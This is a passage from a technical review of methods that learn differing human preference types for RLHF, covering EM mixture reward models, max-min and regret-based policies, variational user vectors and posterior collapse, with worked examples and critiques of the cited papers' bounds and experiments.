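Expectation-maximization only needs the probability of each answer under each type, and a neural network can supply that just as a list of scores can. Each type gets its own reward model or its own copy of the language model, and the M-step becomes a round of ordinary training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit reward models in this way and then train one policy for the worst-off type. Three later papers differ in what receives a type, how firmly the algorithm assigns it, and what the developer ends up with:

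| Paper | What receives a type | Assignment | Mixture weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | A person | Hard | None | K reward models, then one policy |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | A person | Soft | One set for everyone | K policies, then one policy |
| *MiCRo* | A single comparison | Soft | Depend on the prompt | K reward models and a router |
| Li and colleagues | A single ranking | Soft | One set for everyone | K policies |

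None of these papers proves that its fitting step finds the true types. Their theorems concern identifiability or the error of a single reward model, and EM can still stop at a local optimum.

### What a single reward model costs a minority

Suppose 90% of people choose response a over response b with probability 0.9, and the other 10% choose it with probability 0.1. A single reward model predicts the population average, 0.82, which is 0.08 away from the majority's probability and 0.72 away from the minority's. With two types, the error for type u is (1 − α_u) times the distance between the two types' probabilities, where α_u is the mixture weight of type u.

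Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the alignment gap. The gap is the reward, after the KL penalty, that type u loses because the developer trains the policy on the single reward model instead of on type u's own. For rewards that are linear in known features, the printed bound is

gap ≥ λ ε (1 − α_u) / (64 τ² L D²).

Here τ is the penalty for moving away from π_ref, D is the maximum length of a feature vector, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L depends on the smallest probability the policies assign to any response. The diversity term ε is the distance between another type j and u, minus the largest distance between j and the remaining types.

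The proof supports only a weaker bound because it squares the reward error, so ε(1 − α_u) should also be squared. When that product is 0.1, the printed bound is ten times too large. The bound can also be zero for populations that a single model serves badly. In the earlier example of three types whose rankings form a cycle, ε is zero because all types are equally far apart.

There is also an exact formula for the gap:

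gap = τ · KL(π_single, π_u),

where π_single is the policy trained on the single reward and π_u is the best policy for type u. In the 90/10 example, let τ be 1 and let π_ref pick both responses equally often. The single-reward policy then picks a 82% of the time, while the majority's best policy picks it 90% of the time and the minority's 10%. The majority loses 0.03 and the minority 1.44, nearly 50 times as much.

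### Hard assignment and the worst-off type

The algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* takes the number of types as given and works as follows:

1. For each annotator, multiply the probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's answers. Assign the person to the model with the highest product.
2. Retrain each reward model on the answers of its own annotators. Repeat both steps until the groups settle.
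3. Compute the current policy's average reward under each model, and pick the model with the lowest average.
4. Improve the policy on that reward, minus the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). Return to step 3.

Step 1 has no mixture weights, so it treats a rare type as if it were as common as the others. Suppose the two earlier types, which choose the detailed answer with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, make up 95% and 5% of the population, and each person judges four comparisons. Hard EM with mixture weights put almost nobody in the second group. Without the weights, it assigns everyone who chose the detailed answer at most twice to that group. This is 22% of people, and 79% of them belong to the majority type. The algorithm then estimates the two probabilities as 0.87 and 0.42. Even with 20 comparisons per person, majority members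 make up 16% of the second group.

### Sixty simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues ran their main tests with Tulu2-7B, an open language model. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, following one of two opposed instructions in each of three data sets. In the first, one group chose answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other chose answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. In the second, one group chose concise answers and the other chose very informative ones. In the third, one group chose friendly, funny answers and the other chose unfriendly ones. Each data set had 60 training annotators, split equally between the two groups. After its fourth iteration, EM had assigned all of them to the right group.

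To show how a single reward model treats a minority, the researchers varied the group sizes in the first data set:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss of accuracy comes with the first step, from 1:1 to 2:1. This makes sense because accuracy depends only on which response the model ranks higher, and a slight majority is enough to decide the ranking of a disputed pair.

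They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, judged by each group's standard. In the 10:1 column, the second group in each data set is the minority.

| Group | Max-min policy | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
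| PhD student | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Informative | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

The paper describes EM training only for equal groups, so the 1:1 column is the fairest comparison. The max-min policy gains 0.8 to 8 points over that column. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. No single gain is therefore convincing, although all six comparisons favor the max-min policy.

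A smaller experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews, with 80% of the data favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. The single-reward policy wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote short, positive ones. This compromise was easy to find because the two preferences are compatible.

Two groups of simulated annotators with opposite instructions can show that the training procedure works when the types are clear, but they are much easier to sort into types than real annotators. The researchers knew there were two groups, made them equal in size and gave everyone in a group the same instruction, so the test of EM did not cover rare types, annotators between the groups or uncertainty about K. The experiments with unequal group sizes tested only the single reward model, although an assignment rule without mixture weights should have the most trouble with rare types.

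### EM with direct preference optimization

Chidambaram and colleagues skip the reward models and fit K policies directly. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a link between rewards and policies. If π_k is the best policy for reward r_k after the KL penalty, then

r_k(x, y) = τ log(π_k(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + c_k(x).

The constant c_k(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the policy itself gives type k's choice probabilities. The experiments used τ = 0.1. With this value, for the model to predict a choice with probability 0.9, training must raise the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Over an answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), this is a factor of only 1.25 per token.

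The method is soft EM over annotators. Its M-step trains policy k with DPO, weighting each annotator's answers by type k's responsibility for that annotator. The method also accepts choices among three or more responses, which matters when annotators answer only once.

The printed algorithm starts from K identical copies of the language model with equal weights, and exact EM can never separate these copies. In practice, the researchers started from k-means groups and warn that the result is sensitive to the initialization.

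They tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey answers by country. They simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each answering 32 questions. For each country, they reported the accuracy of the fitted policy that suited it best:

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
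| K-means, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM with DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with true country labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM improves on a single policy by less than half a point on average. Since the paper lists 256 evaluation examples, each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Even using the true labels adds only about one point, so scores on this data set are a weak test of whether a method has found the types.

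EM looks better on the average reward margin between chosen and rejected answers, where it beats even the policies trained with true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that this is because EM finds further structure within countries. The wider margins could also reflect greater confidence, since accuracy does not rise with them. Neither accuracy nor reward margin shows whether EM assigned people to the right type.

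The researchers chose K by looking at reward margins on each group's validation data, and settled on four types for both data sets. Four is correct for the data set with four countries, but the other data set came from the three simulated personalities described earlier.

### Regret instead of reward

Chidambaram and colleagues combine the K policies into one by minimising the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best policy minus the average it gets from the shared one. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards changes both terms equally, so regret doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero point of its reward scale.

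In the earlier example, type A's rewards for responses a and b were 3 and 1, and type B's were 0 and 1. Types A and B therefore have regrets of 0 and 1 for response a, and 2 and 0 for response b. The rule picks a, and adding 5 to type B's rewards doesn't change that, although it reversed the max-min choice. Regret still depends on the size of a type's reward gaps, so types that answer more consistently count for more. It also depends on the alternatives, because a new response that one type loves raises that type's regret for every other response.

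The simplest version of the method repeats four steps:

1. Give each type a weight, with all weights equal at first.
2. Train the shared policy with DPO for a few batches, counting each person's answers according to the weights of the types they probably belong to.
3. Compute each type's regret.
4. Raise the weights of the types with high regret, and return to step 2.

On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO policy and 3.54 for picking one of the K policies at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26, in the same order. The personality regrets are for the four fitted types, so they don't show the regret for the three real personalities.

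### Weights that depend on the prompt

*MiCRo* also starts with a theorem that single reward models have an irreducible error when the population is a mixture. This error is measured relative to a predictor that knows each annotator's type. If two equally common types choose a response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a single model predicts 0.5 and has an average log loss of 0.69, while the predictor that knows the types has a loss of 0.33. The excess loss is always at least twice the variance of the types' choice probabilities, a bound of 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 in this example.

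The printed bound instead uses each type's average reward gap between the two responses. If both responses come independently from the same language model, that average is zero for every type and the variance term disappears, so the argument has to consider each pair of responses separately.

A perfect mixture model without access to the annotator's type also predicts 0.5 in this example, so it has the same loss as the single model. Fitting several reward models helps here only if other information indicates the type. *MiCRo* tries to infer the type from the prompt and, later, from a description of what the user wants.

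In its first stage, the method keeps a reward model with 3 billion parameters frozen and adds K linear reward functions, or heads. A small network, the router, turns the prompt into mixture weights α_k(x). Gradient descent then trains the heads and the router together to minimise

−log Σ_k α_k(x) σ(r_k(x, y) − r_k(x, y′))

for each comparison in which y beat y′. An extra term pulls the weights towards equality so that one head doesn't take over. The method optimises the same kind of mixture likelihood as EM but doesn't link answers by the same person. A type is therefore a pattern across comparisons, not a group of people.

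The second stage retrains only the router, using comparisons that come with a description such as "provides clear and easy-to-follow instructions". Each head's weight becomes proportional to

old weight × (probability the head gave to the observed choice)^(1/T),

and the router learns to predict the new weights. With T = 1, this is the usual formula for responsibilities. The experiments used T = 0.001 or 0.0001, which makes the assignment almost hard. If two equally weighted heads give the observed choice probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79, T = 0.001 favours the first by about 290,000 to one.

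The data came from HelpSteer2, which has five rating criteria such as correctness and verbosity, and from RPR, which has nine. Average accuracy across the criteria was:

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| *MiCRo* with descriptions | 78.3% | 82.2% |

On RPR, separate heads clearly help. One learned head got 100% of the comparisons on clarity right but only 33% on creativity, while another got 9% right on clarity and 86% on creativity. The method in the last row also benefits from being given the criterion, with 50 labelled examples of each. When the researchers trained the heads on a large general data set and tested them on RPR, the advantage over a single reward model fell from 16 points to one.

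Using too few heads reduced accuracy. Extra heads did little harm because the router gave them low weights, but the router needed more labelled examples as the number of heads grew. The paper suggests removing heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

### MoPLEx and the assignment of single rankings

Li and colleagues' method, MoPLEx, uses soft EM to fit K Plackett–Luce models. Each is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the same 0.6-billion-parameter language model. MoPLEx lengthens each ranking with model-written responses, so it must score many responses in every round of training.

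To save computation, it scores only a few "anchor" responses exactly. It estimates the other scores from the anchors' scores, their gradients and the differences between the texts' input embeddings (the vectors that represent the words). The paper reports errors below 5%, but these are squared relative errors, so the typical error reaches about 22% for the most distant texts. The approximation hardly affected ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback, which was 75.0% with it and 75.6% without it.

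The researchers compared the recovered types with the true labels, after choosing the best matching:

| Method | UltraFeedback, 4 criteria | Persona, 12 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 8% |
| *MaxMin-RLHF* | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| EM with DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| *MiCRo* | 26.6% | 19.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |

These results are weak evidence of how the older methods would do with real annotators. The test requires inferring the type behind each ranking separately, while *MaxMin-RLHF* and EM with DPO rely on many answers from the same person. When it had many answers from each person, *MaxMin-RLHF* assigned all 60 simulated annotators to the correct type.

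The Persona result needs another explanation because its rankings contain only two responses, so the earlier limit of 2/K on correct assignments applies. For 12 equally common types, the limit is 17%, which is about what the older methods achieve. Model-written responses that come last for everyone can't raise this limit. MoPLEx can reach 57% only if the prompts or responses reveal the profile, for example because someone wrote them with that profile in mind. Using such clues would help sort the data set, but it wouldn't recover types from people's choices.

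On UltraFeedback, a ranking of four responses carries much more information, so 70.9% is plausible. But longer rankings explain only part of the advantage. Replacing the Plackett–Luce models in MoPLEx with Bradley–Terry models lowered ranking accuracy only from 75.0% to 71.6%, still well above the 58–61% of the older mixture methods. The ranking accuracies may also be too high, because the paper describes inferring each test ranking's type from the ranking itself and then using that type's model to predict the same ranking.

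### How type errors change the final policy

In the earlier 90/10 population, 1,000 people would split into 900 in the majority, type A, and 100 in the minority, type B. Both types have a reward gap of 2.2, but in opposite directions. If we ignore the KL penalty and set the zero point the same way for both types, the max-min policy picks each response half the time.

Now suppose the algorithm puts 45 members of type A, or 5%, in type B's group because of their answers to other prompts. Of the 145 people in that group, 34.8% now choose response a on average, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.63. The effect on the policy depends on the zero point:

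| Where each type's reward is zero | How often the policy picks a | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| At its less preferred response | 22% | Type A |
| Halfway between the two | 50% | Neither |
| At its preferred response | 78% | Type B |

In the first row, type B seems to gain little from its preferred response, so the policy picks that response more often to compensate. The last row is equivalent to minimising the largest regret. There, type B seems to lose little from response a, so it gets its preferred response only 22% of the time, and its true average loss rises from 1.1 to 1.7. Using regret removes the arbitrary zero point, but in this example the contamination of the minority's group harms the minority. *MaxMin-RLHF* compares the reward models' raw averages, whose zero points are arbitrary, so the error could harm either type.

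If more than 100 members of type A (11% of the majority) end up in type B's group, both fitted models prefer response a. All three versions then pick it every time, and type B bears the whole loss. In the four-answer example above, assignment without mixture weights misplaced 18% of the majority.

Errors in the other direction do much less harm. If 20 members of type B join type A's group, type A's fitted gap falls only from 2.2 to 2.0, and the policy's 50/50 split shifts by about two percentage points.

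*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) tests the effect of wrong cluster labels on film ratings data. Its method uses the labels during policy training but doesn't optimise for the worst-off cluster. With the original labels, accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 71.9% without clusters. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters was 11.3 points, compared with 12.5 without clusters. As the researchers replaced more labels with random ones, accuracy fell and the gap grew, and with entirely random labels the gain in accuracy disappeared.

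A spurious type can also distort the policy. An exact copy of a real type does no harm, because the minimum over types stays the same. But suppose types A and B each make up about half of the population, and a compromise response c suits both. A third "type" comes from ten careless annotators in 1,000:

| Type | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
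| Spurious | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With only the two real types, the max-min policy always picks c, and both types get a reward of 1.5. When the spurious type is added, the policy picks c 40% of the time and a and b 30% each, which gives every type 1.2. Ten careless annotators therefore reduce the other 990 people's reward by a fifth. Minimising the largest regret leads to the same policy, because all three types have the same best and worst rewards. Maximising the average reward would still mean always picking c, because the spurious type would have a weight of only 1%.

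## Variational preference learning and the collapse of the user vector

The EM methods all require choosing the number of types, K, in advance. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, which avoids this choice by replacing each person's type with a continuous vector z. An encoder network infers z from a few of the person's comparisons, and a single reward model r(x, y, z) takes z as an extra input.

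In the language-model version, a training step works as follows:

1. Pick one comparison to predict and up to eight other comparisons by the same person.
2. Turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers with a pretrained language model. A small network merges the chosen and rejected responses of each comparison, and an attention layer merges the comparisons into a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every coordinate of z.
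3. Draw z from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
4. Score the two responses to be predicted with r(x, y, z), and convert the difference into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. Adjust both networks to make the observed answer more probable, minus a penalty on the encoder.

Each comparison appears four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the person's other answers. The encoder can produce a vector for a new person from a few answers, without retraining. Like the methods that group people, VPL needs annotator identifiers.

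### The lower bound

Let L_u(z) be the probability of all of person u's answers if the person's vector is z, and let p(z) be the prior, usually a standard normal distribution. The likelihood of the answers is the integral of p(z) L_u(z) over all z, which is the mixture formula with an integral in place of the sum over types. No formula gives its value when r is a neural network. But for any distribution q(z),

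log ∫ p(z) L_u(z) dz = log E_q[p(z) L_u(z)/q(z)] ≥ E_q[log L_u(z)] − KL(q, p).

The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, as in EM. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term is higher when vectors drawn from q make the person's answers more probable, and its second term penalises q for differing from the prior. VPL uses the encoder's output as q and trains both networks to maximise the bound.

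The two sides differ by the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior, the distribution of z given the answers. EM reduces this divergence to zero at every E-step, but VPL's encoder only approximates the posterior, so the likelihood can fall during training.

The normal distribution is also a limitation when the types are discrete. Suppose two types choose a response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and someone chooses it once and rejects it once. EM would give each type a responsibility of one half. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it must either concentrate on one type or cover both. If it covers both, its mean lies between the types, where a person with moderate views would also be.

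### Rewards on different scales

Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of the user vector z, which makes it hard to train one policy for all users. This problem is separate from the reward's arbitrary zero point. It arises because the simulated users never contradict themselves, so the model can always fit their comparisons better by widening the gaps between rewards.

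Their remedy replaces an outcome's reward with the average probability that the person prefers that outcome to others in the data. If three outcomes have rewards of 0, 2 and 10, comparing each with the other two gives 0.06, 0.44 and 1.00. Multiplying the rewards by ten changes these numbers only to 0, 0.5 and 1, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. However, the new numbers are a weaker measure of how strongly someone prefers one outcome, and they depend on which outcomes are in the comparison set.

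In a maze task, this remedy led to better policies than leaving the rewards unscaled or rescaling them in either of two simpler ways, and dividing by the average reward worked very badly.

### Simulated robots and language data

The control experiments used simulated people who disagreed about which point in a maze a robot should reach, where it should put a box or a bowl, or whether it should sort kitchen objects by material or by function. A single reward model averaged the goals or followed the majority. Policies that used VPL's vector succeeded more often in all four tasks, and in the maze they came close to a policy that was given each person's goal. VPL also did better with ten goals in the maze and with 100 simulated people who ranked five places for the bowl. Choosing the questions expected to give the most information about z roughly halved the number needed.

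The language experiments tested reward models but trained no policies. In the *Pets* data, two types agree that birds are best and rabbits worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. In the other data, each type follows one of UltraFeedback's grading criteria, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows accuracy with GPT-2:

| Data | Single reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| *Pets*, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 100% |
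| *Pets*, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With the larger Llama 2 7B, a single run on the two-type data gave 76.4% for VPL and 47.2% for the single model.

These tests make the types easy to find. In *Pets*, the encoder sees only comparisons of cats with dogs, so one answer reveals the type. In the two-type UltraFeedback data, the researchers kept only pairs on which the types disagree, so a model that ignores the person can't do much better than 50%. The encoder's questions came from a fixed pool of 100, or 16 for Llama. VPL still beat the single model when the researchers flipped a quarter of the encoder's answers at test time, but did no better than the single model when they flipped half.

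With four types, VPL fails to account for much of the difference between people. When the researchers kept only the type that values honesty, a single reward model reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. The other three criteria may be harder to predict, but VPL's 61.5% on all four types suggests that its vectors often fail to identify a person's type.

### What VPL offers in place of a guarantee

VPL provides a training objective that is a lower bound on the likelihood, an estimate of how uncertain each person's vector is, and a way to choose informative questions. There is no theorem on how much data it needs to recover the types.

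Even a perfect likelihood would not determine what the user vector means. As with the low-rank user models described earlier, we can rotate every vector and reverse the rotation in the reward model without changing any prediction or the standard normal prior. So no single coordinate has to correspond to a preference such as honesty. More complicated transformations can also preserve the prior while changing the distances between people's vectors. VPL's objective also doesn't require people of the same type to form a cluster.

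The nearest sample-complexity result concerns prediction. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider any reward model that takes the user as an input. For m people with ℓ comparisons each, and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they bound the difference between a fixed model's training loss and its average loss over the population by

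(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/ℓ + V_between))], where g = log(2/δ).

V_within is the average variance of the loss within a person, V_between is the variance of people's average losses, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Collecting more answers per person shrinks only the V_within term, so the bound stays above zero if the number of people is fixed. If V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.011 for 1,000 people with ten answers each and 0.006 for 10,000 people with one answer each.

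The bound seems to favour collecting one answer per person, even though that design hides types best, because it only concerns how closely the training loss matches the population's loss. A model that ignores people's differences can have the same high loss on both. For a model chosen from a large set, g also includes the logarithm of the set's effective size, and Barreto and colleagues' general limit on this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of possible users.

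### Why the vector collapses

Posterior collapse happens when the encoder returns the prior for every user and the reward model does not use z. This can happen because, if the reward model predicts equally well without z, the first term of the lower bound is the same for every q, and the penalty is smallest when q equals the prior.

The user vector stays informative only if it raises the log-likelihood of a person's answers by more than the KL penalty. If the encoder gives one of the earlier 0.9/0.1 types a mean of 1 and the other a mean of −1 in one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 per person. Reading the type from the sign of that coordinate raises the average log-likelihood of each answer by about 0.33, so the gain exceeds the penalty after three answers. For types with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the gain per answer is 0.018, and it takes about 45 answers.

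The number of answers that share one penalty therefore matters. Poddar and colleagues' bound covers a single answer but includes the full penalty for z. Under that objective, using z can't improve the average fit by more than the average penalty, because z can't carry more information about one answer than it carries about the encoder's input, and the average penalty is at least as large as the information about the input. If the reward model can match the population's average choice probabilities, ignoring z is optimal.

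In practice, developers multiply the penalty by a weight β. Poddar and colleagues varied β between 0 and 1 during training in the robot experiments and used 0.0001 for *Pets*. For UltraFeedback they set it to zero, so those results come from an encoder trained without the penalty and don't test the lower bound.

### Collapse and identifiability

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) prove in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood of the data doesn't depend on the hidden variable z at the fitted parameters. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(z) L(z), where L(z) is that likelihood, so it equals the prior p(z) exactly when L(z) is constant.

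Their main example has data from two well-separated clusters and a two-component model that passes each component through a very flexible network. In one best fit, each component matches a different cluster. In another, both components match the whole data set. The two fits have the same likelihood, but in the second, knowing a data point's component gives no information about the point.

With the 0.9/0.1 types, the two-type model and the collapsed model again fit equally well when each person answers once. When each person answers the same question twice, the two-type model's log-likelihood is higher by an average of 0.22 per person. Answers known to come from the same person therefore rule out the collapsed fit, but only if the objective scores them jointly, using one shared vector for that person.

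Wang and colleagues avoid collapse by building models in which different values of z always give different distributions of data. This protects against an exact collapse, though the differences could still be tiny. A collapsed vector is sometimes correct, because z has nothing to describe if everyone shares one reward function. A developer with real annotators may not know whether they do.

The theorem assumes that the encoder computes the posterior exactly. Collapse can also start during training, when the encoder's early output is mostly noise and the reward model can more easily learn to predict without z. The likelihood then provides almost no training signal for the encoder, and even a weak penalty can pull its output to the prior.

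### Active vectors that predict nothing

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) report this kind of collapse in VPL. They count a coordinate of z as an active unit if the variance of its mean μ across the evaluation data exceeds 0.005. With no active units, the encoder returns practically the same vector for every user.

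They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and three penalty weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. On the four-type UltraFeedback data, VPL had no active units at any setting. The table shows the results for the middle weight, including those of their own method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL):

| Data and model | Single model, accuracy | VPL, accuracy | VPL, active units | SPL, accuracy | SPL, active units |
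|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

SPL's accuracy on four types was between 61.5% and 62.5% at all three weights. These accuracies are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues, because Kim and Kim's data sets are much larger and seem to include many pairs on which the types agree.

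The two-type rows show why active units alone are not evidence of recovery. VPL's vectors varied widely between people, but its accuracy was the same as the single model's. With the 8B model and the lowest weight, VPL had no active units and still scored 62.5%. A vector can vary for reasons unrelated to preferences. For instance, it might record the topics of a person's questions.

The size of the penalty can't explain these results. At a weight of 0.000003, even a penalty of 100 cancels a log-likelihood gain of only 0.0003 per answer, and SPL's accuracy shows that a useful vector existed. With two types, VPL collapsed at the lowest weight but not at the middle one, which is the opposite of what a strong penalty would cause. Training dynamics are a more likely explanation. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy answers and complex texts make the encoder unstable, while the reward model can already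 predict fairly well from the prompt and response.

### The swap test and the swap-guided remedy

The swap test checks whether the encoder responds to a person's choices. Kim and Kim exchange the chosen and rejected responses in all of a person's comparisons and run the encoder again. If the vector describes preferences, it should change, because the swapped choices express the opposite preferences. A vector that records only the topics of the questions would stay the same, so the test catches a failure that measuring active units does not detect.

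The 3B encoder passed the swap test on *Pets* because the swap reversed the sign of μ and left the spread unchanged. With the 8B model, the swap changed neither the sign nor the spread. An encoder can pass even if the reward model doesn't use its vector, so Kim and Kim also replaced z with random noise from the prior and measured how much worse the predictions became. For collapsed runs, the difference was negligible.

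SPL turns the pattern from the successful run into a training rule with three parts:

- **A swap loss.** It is lowest when the swap reverses the direction of μ and keeps the spread the same.
- **A flow.** A sequence of invertible steps shifts and rescales the vector, so that its distribution need not be normal. Encoder features that reverse under the swap control the shifts, and features that stay the same control the scaling.
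- **Adaptive conditioning.** The vector rescales and shifts the features of each response before the reward model scores them, where VPL simply appends the vector to the features.

The swap loss compares directions, so two tiny vectors that point in opposite directions satisfy it almost as well as two large ones. This may be why it did little alone. The table shows what each part added for the 8B model on four types:

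| Parts used | Accuracy | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| Swap loss | 57.2% | 0% |
| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Swap loss and flow | 62.1% | 94% |
| Flow and conditioning | 62.1% | 93% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

With the 3B model, removing the swap loss but keeping the other two parts lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%, although 79% of units stayed active. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, the full method still reached 61.4% with the same model.

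SPL also needs enough comparisons from each person. When the encoder received only two to four, SPL's accuracy fell to 58.1%, against 56.9% for the single model. Kim and Kim plot clearer clusters for SPL than for VPL, but they don't report how many people a clustering algorithm would assign to the correct type.

### A mixture prior for separate devices

Collapse is a particular risk in federated learning, where each device (a client) keeps its own comparisons and shares only model updates and summary statistics. Because each client has little data, the penalty can easily outweigh the gain from a personal vector. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standard normal prior with a mixture of the distributions that other clients have learned. Each client learns how much weight to give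 the others, using a smooth approximation to picking one of them. The vector stays continuous, but the penalty is now small when a client's distribution is close to those of similar clients, so the mixture suits a population of types better than a single normal distribution does.

A second term pulls each client's vector towards one of two perpendicular prototypes, which the server assigns by clustering the clients into two groups of equal size. For one of the two language models tested, the researchers also hid the base model's scores on half of the training steps, which forces predictions to depend on z.

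They simulated the types by giving half of the clients only HH-RLHF comparisons about helpfulness and the other half only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' answers with those of a fixed baseline. With ten clients and the model Gemma 2B, the win rates were:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy (federated DPO) | 52.3% | 83.1% |
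| VPL with a standard normal prior | 66.8% | 89.2% |
| VPL with the mixture prior and prototypes | 73.2% | 96.3% |

In a separate test with clients excluded from training, plain VPL's helpfulness win rate fell from 56.2% to 49.3%, while the new method's fell only from 65.3% to 63.2%.

Koo and colleagues cite plots in which the two groups overlap as evidence that plain VPL collapsed. But a fully collapsed vector could not explain a 14-point lead over the shared policy. The printed model is also a problem, because it adds a term to the scores for "first response" and "second response" that depends only on z, not on what the responses contain. For a fixed z, such a term can express a habit of choosing the first response but not a preference for harmless ones. Either the code differs from the formula, or the gains have another source.

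### Independent tests of VPL

Other groups have mostly tested VPL as a baseline for predicting choices. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, ran its released code on four benchmarks, two of them with real users. Accuracy for people in the training data was:

| Benchmark | People | Single reward model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 63.0% | 59.6% |
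| Reddit TL;DR, 100 labels each | Real | 63.2% | 57.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 80.3% | 64.9% |

VPL kept its original GPT-2 here, while the single reward model used features from a stronger network. The results on real users are discouraging, but because the networks differed, they don't isolate the effect of the user vector.

Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce the four-type UltraFeedback test with a simpler model, which gives each person a weight for each of 32 learned features. The simpler model reached 61.6%, practically the same as the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues report. Barreto and colleagues also point out that the original language tests covered only users who were already in the training data.

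Other results are more favourable. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), VPL was the strongest of the methods that learn from a user's comparisons, and matched the paper's own ranker within noise. However, the paper derived its comparisons from overlap with texts the users had written, not from people's choices. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) tested a separate implementation of VPL, written before the code was public, and it did well on personal questions. It used 16 comparisons per person while the rival methods used two or four, which may explain part of its success.

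Training can also fail outright. In two robot tasks in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), the encoder began to return invalid numbers. The paper calls this numerical breakdown posterior collapse, although it is not a return to the prior. Giving the encoder fewer comparisons at a time often made training more stable.

That fix has a drawback, because a person's vector should become more accurate as they give more answers. However, VPL may not benefit much from extra answers anyway. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), VPL predicted new users' preferences well after 10 answers, but no better after 20.

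## Choosing a method and testing the recovered types

Checking how many answers each person gave, and whether different people judged the same responses, is enough to rule out most methods without comparing their guarantees. The published guarantees are hard to compare because some count people and others count comparisons per type. Oh and Shah's tensor bound is about K^3.5 n³ people, or ℓK^3.5 n³ comparisons in total if each person gives ℓ answers. The clustering bound is K max{n, m} comparisons per type, or K² max{n, m} in total. The total is K²n if only the types' scores matter. Wu and colleagues make a similar conversion and put the tensor bound at K^1.5 n³ comparisons per type, which has the same power of n as Oh and Shah's theorem but a lower power of K.

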